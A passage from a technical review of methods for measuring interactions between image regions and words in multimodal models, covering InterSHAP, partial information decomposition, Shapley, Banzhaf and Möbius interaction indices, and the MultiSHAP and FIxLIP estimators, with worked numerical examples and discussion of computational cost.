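where Δ is the second-order difference between the whole image and the whole text, and each e is the change in score that one modality produces by itself. With the scores from the earlier synergy example, now applied to the whole image and the whole text, the share is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 79%. With more than two modalities, InterSHAP calculates a score for every pair using the Shapley interaction index, which averages over the other modalities present.

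The number of combinations to score doubles with every modality added, but it doesn't matter whether the image has 49 patches or 4,784.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on synthetic data with a known structure. It gave 99.7% on a function that requires both modalities together and 0% on a function that requires only one. They also trained neural networks on four kinds of data and compared InterSHAP with the loss under EMAP.

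| Where the data held the answer | InterSHAP | Loss of F1 score under EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.2% | 0 points |
| Only in the combination | 98.0% | 43.5 points |
| In each modality separately | 38.6% | 1.8 points |
| Nowhere (random data) | 57.8% | 0.6 points |

Wenderoth and colleagues present the last row as a strength of InterSHAP, even though the network had nothing to learn, because the method measures what a network does whether or not its answers are right. This is reasonable, since a network that fits noise can easily end up depending on meaningless combinations, and an explanation of its output should include them. A high InterSHAP score is therefore no evidence that a model combines image and text usefully.

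A low score can also be misleading. For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages the signed interactions before taking the absolute value, so the score is zero if Δ is +0.4 for half the examples and −0.4 for the other half. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to keep errors from inflating the score, and they also offer a version that scores each example separately. Even that version can miss interactions that cancel within one example, which can happen whenever features are merged.

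With more than two modalities, the percentage becomes harder to interpret. On data that required every modality, it fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Part of the reason may be that InterSHAP measures interactions only between pairs. Suppose a model scores 1 when all four modalities are present and 0 otherwise. No modality has any effect alone, so the percentage should be 100%. But the formula divides the four-way interaction among pairs in a way that leaves each modality with a contribution of −0.25, and the result is 67%. The same calculation gives 75% for three modalities, well below the measured 88.8%, so pairwise scoring can't fully explain the networks' results.

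### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID) comes from information theory. It starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an input reduces uncertainty about an output, and divides it into four parts: information that image and text both provide (redundancy, R), information that only the image provides (U₁), information that only the text provides (U₂), and information available only from the two together (synergy, S). If Y is the model's answer, X₁ the image and X₂ the text, then

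$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$
$$I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = R + U_2.$$

Two coin tosses can stand for the image and the text. If the answer is "yes" when the coins match and "no" otherwise, neither coin alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. The synergy is one bit and the other parts are zero.

PID has four unknowns but only three equations, so it needs another rule. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses a common one. Among all joint distributions that preserve each input's individual relationship to the answer, the rule selects the one in which the two inputs together provide the least information about the answer. Synergy is the actual information minus this minimum.

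High synergy in this sense doesn't rule out an additive model, so synergy isn't the same as interaction. For example, the number of heads in two coin tosses is a sum, and so additive. If that number is the answer, the two coins together provide 1.5 bits about it and each alone provides 0.5. The rule allows a hypothetical case in which the coins always agree, while each still relates to the number of heads exactly as before. The second coin then adds nothing to the first, so the minimum is 0.5 bits and the synergy is 1 bit. Two thirds of the information counts as synergy even though the second-order difference is zero.

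These quantities are also hard to estimate when the inputs are long lists of numbers. On the synthetic data of Wenderoth and colleagues, estimated synergy was higher for the network trained on random data (0.48) than for the network that needed both modalities (0.39).

### Synergy in large vision-language models

Several studies in 2026 applied PID to large vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Xiu and colleagues analyzed 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model with both inputs intact and with random noise replacing the internal representation of either the image or the text. They then trained small neural networks to estimate the four parts across each dataset.

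Redundancy and image-only information were consistently small, so the models differed mainly in synergy and text-only information. On MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, synergy was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on MMBench and on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photo (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). They also tended to lose more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image (0.81 and 0.74). Synergy was less strongly correlated with accuracy on medical questions (0.43) and on questions about relations between objects (0.36, not statistically significant).

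*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in 20 models on six benchmarks. The table shows results for two of these models on MMBench and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions.

| Model and benchmark | Synergy (bits) | Text-only information (bits) | Accuracy | Accuracy without image |
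|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMBench | 1.22 | 0.75 | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU | 0.32 | 0.82 | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemma3-27B, MMBench | 0.15 | 1.78 | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemma3-27B, MMMU | 0.02 | 1.90 | 57.4% | 57.1% |

The accuracies without an image are suspiciously high. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo, the models score 73% to 84% without the photo, while guessing gives about 50%. Until someone explains or reproduces these figures, the small losses from removing the image are weak evidence that a model ignores it.

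Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about synergy. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of GQA questions and found that text-only information made up about 82% of the total in the last layer. Their abstract gives synergy as below 2%, but their results for LLaVA-1.5 work out at 2.5% to 11%, depending on the task.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as text. Xiu and colleagues use the question as it enters the model. Wu and colleagues use the model's internal representation of the question at each layer, and by the last layer this representation also contains information from the image. Visual information that has moved into the question's representation, a process Wu and colleagues describe, then counts as text-only information. Their 82% therefore doesn't mean that the model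 could answer without the image.

The absolute numbers are also doubtful. For LLaVA-1.5, the four parts add up to between 14 and 32 bits per task. GQA has about 1,800 possible answers, so an answer can carry at most 10.8 bits. The method treats the data as approximately Gaussian, which may explain the excess. The shares may still be useful for comparing layers, but not for measuring how much information the model has about the answer.

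*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures synergy similarly to EMAP. It compares how much the model's internal state reveals about the correct answer when images and texts match and when the images are shuffled. Across 22 models and 11 benchmarks, average synergy relative to total information was 2.24 for questions that the text alone can answer, 3.56 for questions that require looking at the image, and 3.55 for questions that require combining facts from both. The measure therefore separates questions that need the image from those that don't, but it doesn't single out questions that need facts from both. The four parts, of which synergy is one, also add up to between 4.5 and 6 times the total information, so they are separate indicators rather than a decomposition.

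All four studies need access to a model's internal representations, which rules out most commercial models. Their main results also describe datasets, whereas InterSHAP and *DIME* can be applied to a single prediction. Fang and colleagues calculate scores for individual examples, but they use them only for ranking and stress that the scores do not truly decompose a single prediction.

### More than two modalities

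PID treats each modality as one unit, but its number of parts still grows combinatorially with the number of modalities. There are 4 parts for two modalities, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Each part corresponds to a collection of groups of modalities in which no group contains another. The part is the information that every group in the collection provides. With image, text and audio, for example, one part is the information available both from the audio alone and from the image and text together.

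Fang and colleagues avoid the 18 parts by treating the question as fixed and dividing only the information that video and audio add to it, which brings the number of parts back to four. They applied this to three models that accept video, audio and text, using questions about music videos. Even for questions meant to require both sight and sound, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch, synergy was only 0.21 to 0.32 bits, compared with 1.25 to 1.42 bits from video alone and 0.55 to 0.65 from audio alone. Removing the audio lowered accuracy on these questions by just 1.6 to 4 percentage points.

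## Deciding what the interaction score should measure

After a test shows that image and text interact, the next task is to find which regions and words are responsible. This requires choosing which output to measure, what to replace masked features with, and how to average over the sets of features left unmasked. Each choice can change the size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, even when the model, image and text stay the same.

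### The output scale

A model that chooses among answers usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two answers, a single logit is enough, and it equals the log-odds. Suppose this logit is −4 with neither the region nor the word, −2 with either alone and 0 with both. The table shows the second-order difference on three scales.

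| Scale | Neither | Region only | Word only | Both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

All three results are correct. The word adds 2 to the logit whether or not the region is visible. It adds 0.10 to the probability without the region and 0.38 with it, so the features reinforce each other on the probability scale. But it multiplies the probability by 6.6 without the region and by only 4.2 with it, so the interaction is negative on the log-probability scale.

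On the probability scale, the result also depends on the model's starting logit. If every logit in the example is 4 points higher, the probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and the difference is −0.28 instead of +0.28. The evidence is the same, but the probabilities have less room to rise before they reach 1. Logits avoid this effect, so they are usually the better choice unless the question is about the probability itself, such as how much a second finding raised a model's confidence in a diagnosis.

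For visual question answering, Wang and Wang use the logit of one answer. They describe it as the predicted answer in their text but use the correct answer in their formula. The two are the same in the example with the two dogs, but in another of their examples the model predicts that the top of a bottle is orange when it is white. Explaining this mistake requires the score for "orange", because the score for "white" explains only what counted for or against the correct answer.

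A patch and a word can also appear to interact in the logit of a single answer without affecting the choice of answer, because adding the same number to the logits of all answers leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting the logit of a competing answer removes this problem. Kang and colleagues did the equivalent for a true-or-false question to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

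For dual encoders, the usual score is cosine similarity, which is the similarity of the two scaled vectors. Baniecki and colleagues multiply it by a constant that each model learned in training, about 100 for CLIP and 112 for SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder. The constant can't create an interaction, but comparing the sizes of interactions in two models requires dividing it out first.

For generated text, Kang and colleagues use the log-probability of the original wording, such as "A dog playing with a basketball." When a sentence is improbable, its log-probability is almost the same as its log-odds, so the discrepancy in the table matters mainly for short, confident answers. The score's dependence on exact wording is a more practical problem. If masking a patch leads the model to write "a puppy with a ball", the score falls although the meaning has hardly changed. Kang and colleagues mention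 scoring similarity of meaning instead.

### What replaces a masked feature

Masking should remove information without adding any, which is difficult because the model always receives something in place of the missing feature. Setting a patch to zero in the original image makes it black, which counts as evidence if the question is whether a car is black. Vision models usually subtract an average color from the image before processing it, and a patch set to zero after that step is medium gray. Baniecki and colleagues set patches to zero after the subtraction.

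Blurring is gentler but removes less information. For the basketball photo, Kang and colleagues divided the image into a 6×8 grid and blurred the masked cells. The model may still recognize a basketball from an orange blur, which would make the measured interaction between dog and ball too small.

Text offers more options:

- **A mask token.** This option, which Wang and Wang use, works best for models that saw the token in training, such as those based on BERT, a language model that learned to fill in masked words.
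- **An unknown-word token.** Kang and colleagues use the token that stands for words missing from a model's vocabulary.
- **Attention masking.** Baniecki and colleagues leave the word in its position but prevent the rest of the model from taking information from it. They never mask the markers at the start and end of the text.
- **Deletion.** Removing the word leaves no artificial token behind, but it moves all later words forward and may produce a different, grammatical sentence.

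A simple way to check whether a mask is neutral is to mask the whole input and look at the model's score. If the score strongly favors one answer, the mask is not neutral. Baniecki and colleagues found that this score stayed about constant across texts of different lengths, as it should if the mask carries no information.

One can also replace a feature with other meaningful content. In *CUBE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) give each feature two states chosen in advance and point out that these states, together with the fixed background, define what the explanation is about. For the photo with one white and one brown dog, one could swap the word "white" for "brown", and the brown dog for a second white one. A perfect model then answers "no" in three of the four cases and "yes" only when the question is "Are both dogs white?" and the photo shows two white dogs. If v is 1 for "no" and 0 for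 "yes", the second-order difference is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1.

All four inputs in this example are natural, which is a major advantage, but the result applies only to the contrast between white and brown, and someone has to produce a convincing edited photo. This approach works best for testing a few suspected interactions, while masks are more practical for a broad search.

### When most of the input is missing

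If each of the 226 features in the CLIP example has an even chance of being masked, almost every input keeps between 90 and 136 of them. About half of the image and half of the caption are then missing, in scattered places. CLIP never saw such pairs in training. Baniecki and colleagues warn that heavily masked images become unrecognizable and captions ambiguous. Masking both modalities makes this worse, because neither is left intact to help the model interpret the other.

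Partial masking can also make image and text contradict each other. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, masking hides the faces of a smiling man and child but leaves the word "smiling" in the caption. CLIP scores this pair as less similar than a completely masked pair. An interaction score that includes many such pairs partly measures how the model responds to inputs damaged by masking.

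Baniecki and colleagues respond by giving more weight to lightly masked inputs. They keep each feature with probability p, so a kept set S has the weight

$$p^{|S|}(1-p)^{\,n+m-|S|}.$$

At p = 0.5, every possible set of kept features has equal weight. At p = 0.7 an input keeps 158 of the 226 features on average, and at p = 0.9 it keeps 203. In tests on a smaller CLIP model, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 made the explanations more accurate when up to half of the input was missing, and lowering it to 0.3 did so when more than half was missing. An explanation is therefore most reliable for the degree of masking it was fitted to. Since people usually want to understand the model's response to the complete input, a value above 0.5 is sensible.

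But a high p makes redundancy harder to see. In the earlier example, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.80 when the word "dog" and at least one patch of the dog are visible. If the dog covers four patches, a single patch interacts with the word only when the other three are masked, which happens with probability (1 − p)³. Its average interaction with the word is 0.24 at p = 0.3, 0.09 at p = 0.5 and 0.02 at p = 0.7. Masking the four patches together as one feature avoids this problem.

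### The Möbius coefficient

The remaining choice is how to combine the second-order differences from different kept sets into one score. Most of the common scores can be derived from the Möbius coefficient, which measures what a set of features adds beyond everything its smaller subsets add, with all other features masked. For a set T, it is

$$a(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

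For a pair, this is the second-order difference Δ with nothing else visible. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of a kept set gives back its score exactly:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T).$$

An input with two patches and two words is enough to compare the interaction scores. Suppose the pair made up of one patch and one word has a Möbius coefficient of 0.20, the set of all four features has a coefficient of 0.24, and all other coefficients are zero. The model's score is therefore 0 unless that patch and that word are both visible. It is 0.20 when they are, and rises to 0.44 when all four features are visible.

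The pair's second-order difference is 0.20 when neither or only one of the other patch and the other word is visible, and 0.44 when both are. The Möbius coefficient uses only the value with neither visible.

### Averaging over the other features

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices use all four values. Each is a weighted average

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S} w(S)\, \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

over all kept sets S that contain neither i nor j. They differ only in the weights:

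$$w_{\text{Shapley}}(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(n+m-|S|-2)!}{(n+m-1)!}, \qquad w_{\text{Banzhaf}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n+m-2}}.$$

The Banzhaf index weights every kept set equally, which is equivalent to making each other feature visible with probability one half. In the example, the index is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.44)/4 = 0.26. The Shapley index gives equal weight to every number of visible features. In the example, the averages for zero, one and two visible features are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.44, and each counts for a third, so the index is 0.28.

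| Score | The chosen pair | Each other pair | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0.20 | 0 | How much do the two features interact when everything else is masked? |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.28 | 0.08 | How much do they interact on average if every number of other visible features is equally likely? |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.26 | 0.06 | How much do they interact on average if each other feature is visible half the time? |
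| Fourier coefficient | 0.065 | 0.015 | How much higher is the score when both are visible or both masked than when only one is visible? (on a scale four times smaller than Banzhaf) |

The third column shows how a larger interaction affects the scores of the pairs within it. The two patches have no interaction of their own, yet the Shapley index gives them 0.08 because both belong to the set of four. An interaction among t features affects a pair's difference only when the other t − 2 members are visible. Under the Banzhaf weights, the probability of this is (1/2)^(t−2). *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares the indices and lists the probability under the Shapley weights as 1/(t − 1). For a set of four, the probabilities are 1/4 and 1/3, and multiplying each by the interaction of 0.24 gives the 0.06 and 0.08 in the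 table.

The gap widens quickly for larger sets. When ten features interact, each pair receives 1/256 of the interaction under Banzhaf but 1/9 under Shapley. A set of ten has 45 pairs, so their Shapley scores add up to five times the original interaction. A map of Shapley scores can therefore show many moderately strong pairs when the model depends on one large combination.

With the masks weighted by p, the leaked share is p^(t−2). At p = 0.7 the chosen pair scores 0.32, and as p approaches 1 its score approaches 0.44, which is the difference measured with everything else visible. Leakage is not necessarily an error, because near the complete input, removing the word does disable both interactions. But the score doesn't show that the pair could produce the whole effect alone.

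### When the indices disagree about the sign

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example in which 11 people work on a task. The task needs at least two of them, so one person alone achieves nothing. In a group of two or more, each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair reduces the total by 0.1 because they may not cooperate. One would expect an interaction of about −0.1 for each pair.

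The second-order difference is −0.1 whenever at least two other people are present. With nobody else present it is +1.9, because the pair makes the task possible, and with one other person it is −1.1. The Shapley index gives each group size a tenth of the weight, so these two cases count for a fifth of the total and the index is exactly zero. The Banzhaf index weights all groups equally, and few are that small, so it is −0.11.

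The same can happen with an image and a question if a model behaves oddly when almost everything is masked. The Shapley index gives these heavily masked inputs considerable weight, which is a good reason to prefer the Banzhaf index or its p-weighted version for multimodal models.

### Axioms and the best-fitting pairwise model

The Shapley value is popular for single features because it is the only score that satisfies four reasonable requirements, or axioms. Tsai and colleagues extend them to interactions:

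- **Linearity:** if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its interaction scores.
- **Symmetry:** features that always have the same effect receive the same scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output has no interactions.
- **Efficiency:** the scores of all sets up to the chosen order add up to the difference between the complete and the fully masked input.

For interactions, these axioms no longer determine a unique index. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices satisfy the first three but not efficiency. In the four-feature example, the Shapley scores of the six pairs add up to 0.68, although the model's score never exceeds 0.44. Scores from these indices should therefore not be presented as shares of the prediction.

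The Banzhaf index is also useful for merging features. If two patches become one feature, that feature's interaction with a word equals the sum of the patches' separate interactions with it. Merging the two patches in the example gives 0.32, which is 0.26 + 0.06. The Shapley index also gives 0.32 after merging, but its separate scores add up to 0.36. The rule applies to one merge of two features at a time, because each merge can change the scores of the remaining features.

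Tsai and colleagues propose a different starting point. They look for the model with only single-feature and pairwise effects that best predicts v, by minimizing

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - e_0 - \sum_{i \in S} e_i - \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{\{i,j\}}\Big)^2,$$

where μ(S) is the weight of each kept set. They call the resulting scores faithful. If all kept sets have equal weight, the faithful score of a pair is the same as its Banzhaf index, 0.26 in the example. With weights based on the Shapley value, which also require exact predictions for the complete and the fully masked input, the score is 0.272. This second version, Faith-Shap, satisfies all four axioms, and it is the only best-fitting index that does. In the example with 11 people, it gives each pair −0.091, close to the expected −0.1.

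The weights determine where the pairwise model makes its errors. In the four-feature example, the equally weighted model predicts 0.365 for the complete input instead of 0.44. Faith-Shap predicts 0.44, but it gives each single feature an effect of −0.048, although no feature has any effect alone. These negative values offset the positive scores that the pairs receive from the interaction of all four features. A faithful score is therefore best understood as part of a prediction formula, because an individual term can be misleading if the model has strong higher-order interactions.

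### The Fourier coefficient

The Fourier coefficient of a pair is the average of v over all kept sets, with a plus sign if both features are visible or both are masked and a minus sign if only one is visible. In the example, three sets with a score of 0.20 and one with 0.44 get plus signs, and all other sets score zero, so the coefficient is 1.04/16 = 0.065. For any pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the Banzhaf index, so the two rank pairs in the same order. For three features, the factor is an eighth, and the sign reverses under Kang and colleagues' convention. One should therefore convert Fourier coefficients before comparing interactions of different orders.

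Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients because small errors in v remain small, whereas Möbius coefficients can amplify them. The Möbius coefficient of a set of ten features combines 1,024 scores, so independent errors of the same typical size in those scores produce an error 32 times as large in the coefficient.

The choice of score also affects sparsity. The four-feature example has only two nonzero Möbius coefficients, but all 16 of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero. A model whose score depends only on whether the number of visible features is odd or even has one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but all its Möbius coefficients are nonzero. This matters for sparse Fourier search, which assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large.

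### What a program actually computes

A program may not compute the index it is said to compute. Wang and Wang say they use the Shapley interaction index, but their formula has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which would give 0.14 instead of 0.28 in the example. Their published algorithm instead draws every kept set with equal probability, so it estimates the Banzhaf index, which is 0.26. Their text also mentions balancing the sample by set size, which would give the Shapley index if every size counted equally. Anyone comparing scores from different programs should first check the sampling and scaling, ideally on a small value function with known answers.

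Unless the model has a special structure that allows a shortcut, computing the exact Shapley, Banzhaf, faithful or Fourier score of even one pair requires the model's output for all 2^(n+m) kept sets, because every kept set belongs to one of the four-score differences and each difference has a nonzero weight. Thies and colleagues tested every kept set only for inputs with at most 25 features. An input with 25 features takes about 34 million calls, or 39 days at ten calls per second. The Möbius coefficient of a pair takes only four calls, but they measure the pair with everything else masked, where the model behaves least like it normally does.

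## Scoring every pair of an image region and a word

Exact pair scores are infeasible to compute for most inputs, but a random sample of kept sets is enough to estimate them. The error depends on the sample size and on how much the second-order difference varies, not on how many kept sets exist. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of feature sets that need a score, so the most common compromise is to score only pairs.

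### MultiSHAP: one pair at a time

Wang and Wang estimate the interaction between every image patch and every text token. Their method, MultiSHAP, works as follows:

1. Draw a random kept set S from all patches and tokens, and run the model on it.
2. For each pair of a patch and a token that are both missing from S, run the model with the patch added, with the token added, and with both added.
3. Calculate the second-order difference from the four scores and add it to the pair's running total.
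4. Repeat this for K kept sets, then divide each pair's total by the number of differences in it.

The question "Are both dogs white?" has five tokens, including the question mark, so 49 patches give 245 pairs. A random kept set omits about half the patches and half the tokens, so it omits both members of about a quarter of the pairs. With K = 128, each score therefore averages about 32 differences. Halving the error requires four times as many kept sets.

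The published algorithm needs about 23,600 model calls for this question. Just over half of them are repeats, because the score with a given patch added is the same whichever token it is tested with. Storing these scores reduces the number to about 11,400. In both versions, the number of calls grows in proportion to K × m × n, the number of kept sets times the number of tokens times the number of patches. With 49 patches on an Apple M2 Max laptop, Wang and Wang needed 17.5 seconds per example for K = 32 and 70 seconds for K = 128. For the largest Claude image (4,784 tokens) and a 30-token text, K = 128 would take about 4.9 million calls, or more than five days at ten calls per second.

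### Sampling by size

MultiSHAP's published algorithm estimates the Banzhaf index, not the Shapley index. The paper's text describes stratified sampling, which balances the sample across set sizes, and Wang and Wang report that this lowers the K needed by about 30%.

Drawing the same number of kept sets of each size would not produce the Shapley index either. A kept set contributes to a pair's score only when it omits both members of the pair, and small sets omit both much more often than large ones. The differences would therefore come from inputs that show, on average, only a quarter of the other features. In the earlier four-feature example, where the Shapley index is 0.28 and the Banzhaf index is 0.26, this procedure would give 0.224.

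One way to correct this is to weight each difference by the inverse of the probability that a kept set of that size omits both features, then divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights. The other is to draw separate kept sets for each pair from the remaining features, with every size equally likely.

### A medical case

Wang and Wang applied MultiSHAP to GestaltMML, a model that diagnoses rare genetic diseases from text and a photo of the patient's face. Asked "What is the most likely diagnosis?" about one patient, the model correctly answered Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Typical signs include joined eyebrows and a long groove between the nose and upper lip. The strongest positive interactions were in these areas and around the eyes. Over the whole image, positive interactions added up to 45.59 and negative ones to 38.92.

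For another patient with the same syndrome, the model wrongly diagnosed Robinow syndrome. Negative interactions outweighed positive ones (27.41 against 23.36) and were concentrated around the eyes and mouth. Wang and Wang conclude that the model suppressed important visual evidence. This is plausible if v is the score for the correct diagnosis, as in their formula. If v is the score for the predicted diagnosis, as they write in the text, the negative interactions lowered the score for the wrong diagnosis and cannot explain the mistake.

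The question is also the same for every patient and contains no clinical information. An interaction between the eyes and the word "diagnosis" shows that the eyes have more effect on the score when the word is visible, but we can learn little from this about the medical reasoning.

The heat maps in both cases show each patch's average interaction with all the question's tokens, so opposite interactions can cancel. In the photo of the two dogs, for example, the word "both" interacted negatively with the dogs and "are" interacted positively. Wang and Wang also provide a separate map for each token, which avoids this problem and is better for explaining a prediction.

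The scores may also reflect sampling noise, which is positive about as often as negative. If there were no real interactions, positive scores would therefore make up about 50% of the total strength. The averages for Wang and Wang's four datasets range from 51.5% to 55.8%, which could come from positive and negative interactions that nearly balance or from a large amount of noise. One way to check is to split the sampled kept sets into two halves and see whether both produce the same map.

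More samples don't help with interactions that involve more than two features. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) tested MultiSHAP on questions such as whether a red circle is to the left of a blue pentagon, and found that it also highlighted matching objects in the wrong place. Whether a circle fits the question depends on the circle, the pentagon and the word "left" together, and a pair can include only two of these.

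### FIxLIP: fitting all pairs together

Baniecki and colleagues estimate all the interactions at once with FIxLIP. They run the model on many randomly masked inputs and fit the pairwise model described earlier to the scores. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are 25,652 numbers to estimate: the constant, 226 single effects and 25,425 pair effects. The fit therefore requires at least that many scores.

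FIxLIP uses each model call more fully than MultiSHAP does. Every score helps to estimate all the effects, whereas most of MultiSHAP's calls add a particular patch and token and are used only for that pair. But MultiSHAP holds the rest of the input fixed while it adds the two features, so other changes can't obscure their interaction. FIxLIP's regression has to separate the effects of many features that change at the same time.

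In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction was between the token "doll" in the caption and an image patch showing the word "dollar". CLIP gave the pair a high score partly because the two words are spelled similarly. To make thousands of interactions readable, they let the user select one token or patch and see a heat map of only its interactions.

### Reusing masked images and texts

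For dual encoders, FIxLIP pairs every masked image with every masked text, so about 1,448 of each produce 2.1 million scores. By default, it assigns more masks to the modality with more features. The table shows three ways to obtain about 2.1 million scores for 196 patches and 30 tokens, assuming ten encoder runs per second.

| Method | Image encoder runs | Text encoder runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
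| Encoding each image-text combination anew | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 | 4.9 days |
| Equal numbers of images and texts | 1,448 | 1,448 | 5 minutes |
| FIxLIP's default numbers | 9,462 | 222 | 16 minutes |

The measured savings are smaller. For SigLIP-2, the method made model inference more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster. The overall gain is lower because drawing the masks and fitting the regression also take time. The speed-up also depends on how many inputs the hardware can process at once.

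Reusing the masks makes the scores less informative than the same number of independent scores, because one unusual masked text affects its scores with all 9,462 images. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the fitting error is still correct on average, but its variance is at best the same as with 2.1 million independent scores. The worst-case bound on the variance is much higher. With the default numbers in the table, it corresponds to only about 217 independent scores. The variance would be close to this bound if the errors depended only on which words were visible, because additional images would then provide no information. The result applies to the fitting error of a given explanation, so it doesn't directly show how accurate the individual interactions are.

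The grid helps much more with cross-modal pairs than with pairs of patches, because combining the same masked image with another text creates no new combination of visible patches. The image alone has 19,307 effects, including the constant, but the default provides only 9,462 masked images, too few for the regression to determine every effect. The text likewise has 466 effects but only 222 masked texts. Explaining this larger CLIP model with all 25,425 pairs would therefore require more masks, even though the grid provides 2.1 million scores.

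The method also requires drawing the image and text masks independently. This works for the p-weighted Banzhaf index, where each feature stays visible with the same probability p. In the Shapley index, the weight of a set of visible features depends on its total size across the image and text, and Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether such weights can be split between the modalities. For their Shapley version, they therefore ran the model separately on each masked input, and obtained 131,072 scores in about the time the grid took to produce 2,097,152.

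The Shapley interaction index of the previous section equals the average of the p-weighted score over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the four-feature example, the p-weighted score is 0.20 + 0.24p², and its average is 0.28, the Shapley index. One could therefore still estimate the index by calculating a separate grid for each of several values of p and averaging the interactions. This takes more encoder runs but still reuses them.

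### Why fused models need more computation

A fused model has no final image vector to store and compare with every text, so it must process each of the 2.1 million combinations separately. At ten model calls per second, this takes 2.4 days for one prediction.

Scoring can take less computation if the model first processes each modality separately. The model in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* encodes the patches and tokens with two pretrained networks, joins the results into one sequence and passes it to shared layers. The paper masks a feature by setting its encoded version to zero, so the two encoders run only once and only the shared layers have to run again for each mask.

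This is a weaker form of masking because each patch has already picked up information from other patches during encoding, so the encoded grass around a dog may still contain some information about the dog. The paper also leaves an encoder's summary token visible when there is one, and this token can contain information about the whole image or text. The scores describe how the shared layers combine the encoded features, and they can miss interactions with information that has spread to other features.

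### Keeping only the most important features

Baniecki and colleagues reduce the number of pairs by measuring the importance of each feature and keeping only the 72 most important, which leaves 2,556 pairs instead of 25,425. They select features from each modality in proportion to its number of features, so the CLIP example keeps 62 patches and 10 tokens. These form only 620 cross-modal pairs, about a tenth of the original 5,880. Nearly three quarters of the 2,556 pairs consist of two patches.

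Screening assumes that features with strong interactions are also important individually. Suppose a photo shows a white dog and the question is "Is the dog not white?" The invented scores below are the log-odds of the answer "yes".

| | "not" masked | "not" visible |
|---|---|---|
| Dog masked | 0 | 0 |
| Dog visible | +1 | −1 |

The dog raises the score by 1 when "not" is masked and lowers it by 1 when "not" is visible. If both cases are equally likely, the dog's average importance is zero, so screening drops the dog in favor of any background patch with a small effect of its own. The explanation therefore omits the interaction between the dog and "not", which at −2 is the strongest in the example.

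If importance is instead measured with everything else masked, the dog changes the score by 1 and "not" has no effect, so screening would keep the dog and drop the word. Masking one feature at a time in the complete input would keep both, since masking the dog changes the score by 1 and masking "not" changes it by 2. This takes only 227 model calls for 226 features, but it fails when evidence is redundant, as when the model can still recognize the dog from other patches. It therefore makes sense to keep features that are important by either their average effect or their effect in the complete input.

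Another option is to keep every pair in which at least one member is important. With the same 62 patches and 10 tokens, this keeps 3,200 of the 5,880 cross-modal pairs. In the example, "not" has an average importance of −1, so the search would test it with every patch, including the dog. It would miss only pairs in which both features seem unimportant.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* provides some evidence for screening features by importance. The paper selects the most important 30% of features in each modality, divides them into three groups by importance, and forms cross-modal pairs within each group. It estimates each pair's interaction from four random sets of kept features. On movie genres, app screens and hate speech, the strongest interactions were larger in the groups with more important features.

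This supports looking at the most important features first, but the comparison includes no pairs from the other 70%. It also includes no pairs of a very important feature and a less important one, the kind that screening loses in the example with the dog. Four kept sets are too few to estimate any single interaction well, although averaging over many pairs makes the comparison between groups more reliable. One can check a screening rule on a particular input by estimating the interactions for a random sample of the pairs it rejected. Baniecki and colleagues leave better filtering methods to future work.

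### Keeping only the cross-modal pairs

The other shortcut is to keep all 5,880 cross-modal pairs and leave out the 19,545 pairs within the image or the text. This never drops a cross-modal pair because its patch or word has low individual importance. But the regression must still include the individual effects of patches and words. Otherwise, it may attribute a patch's own effect to its interactions with words.

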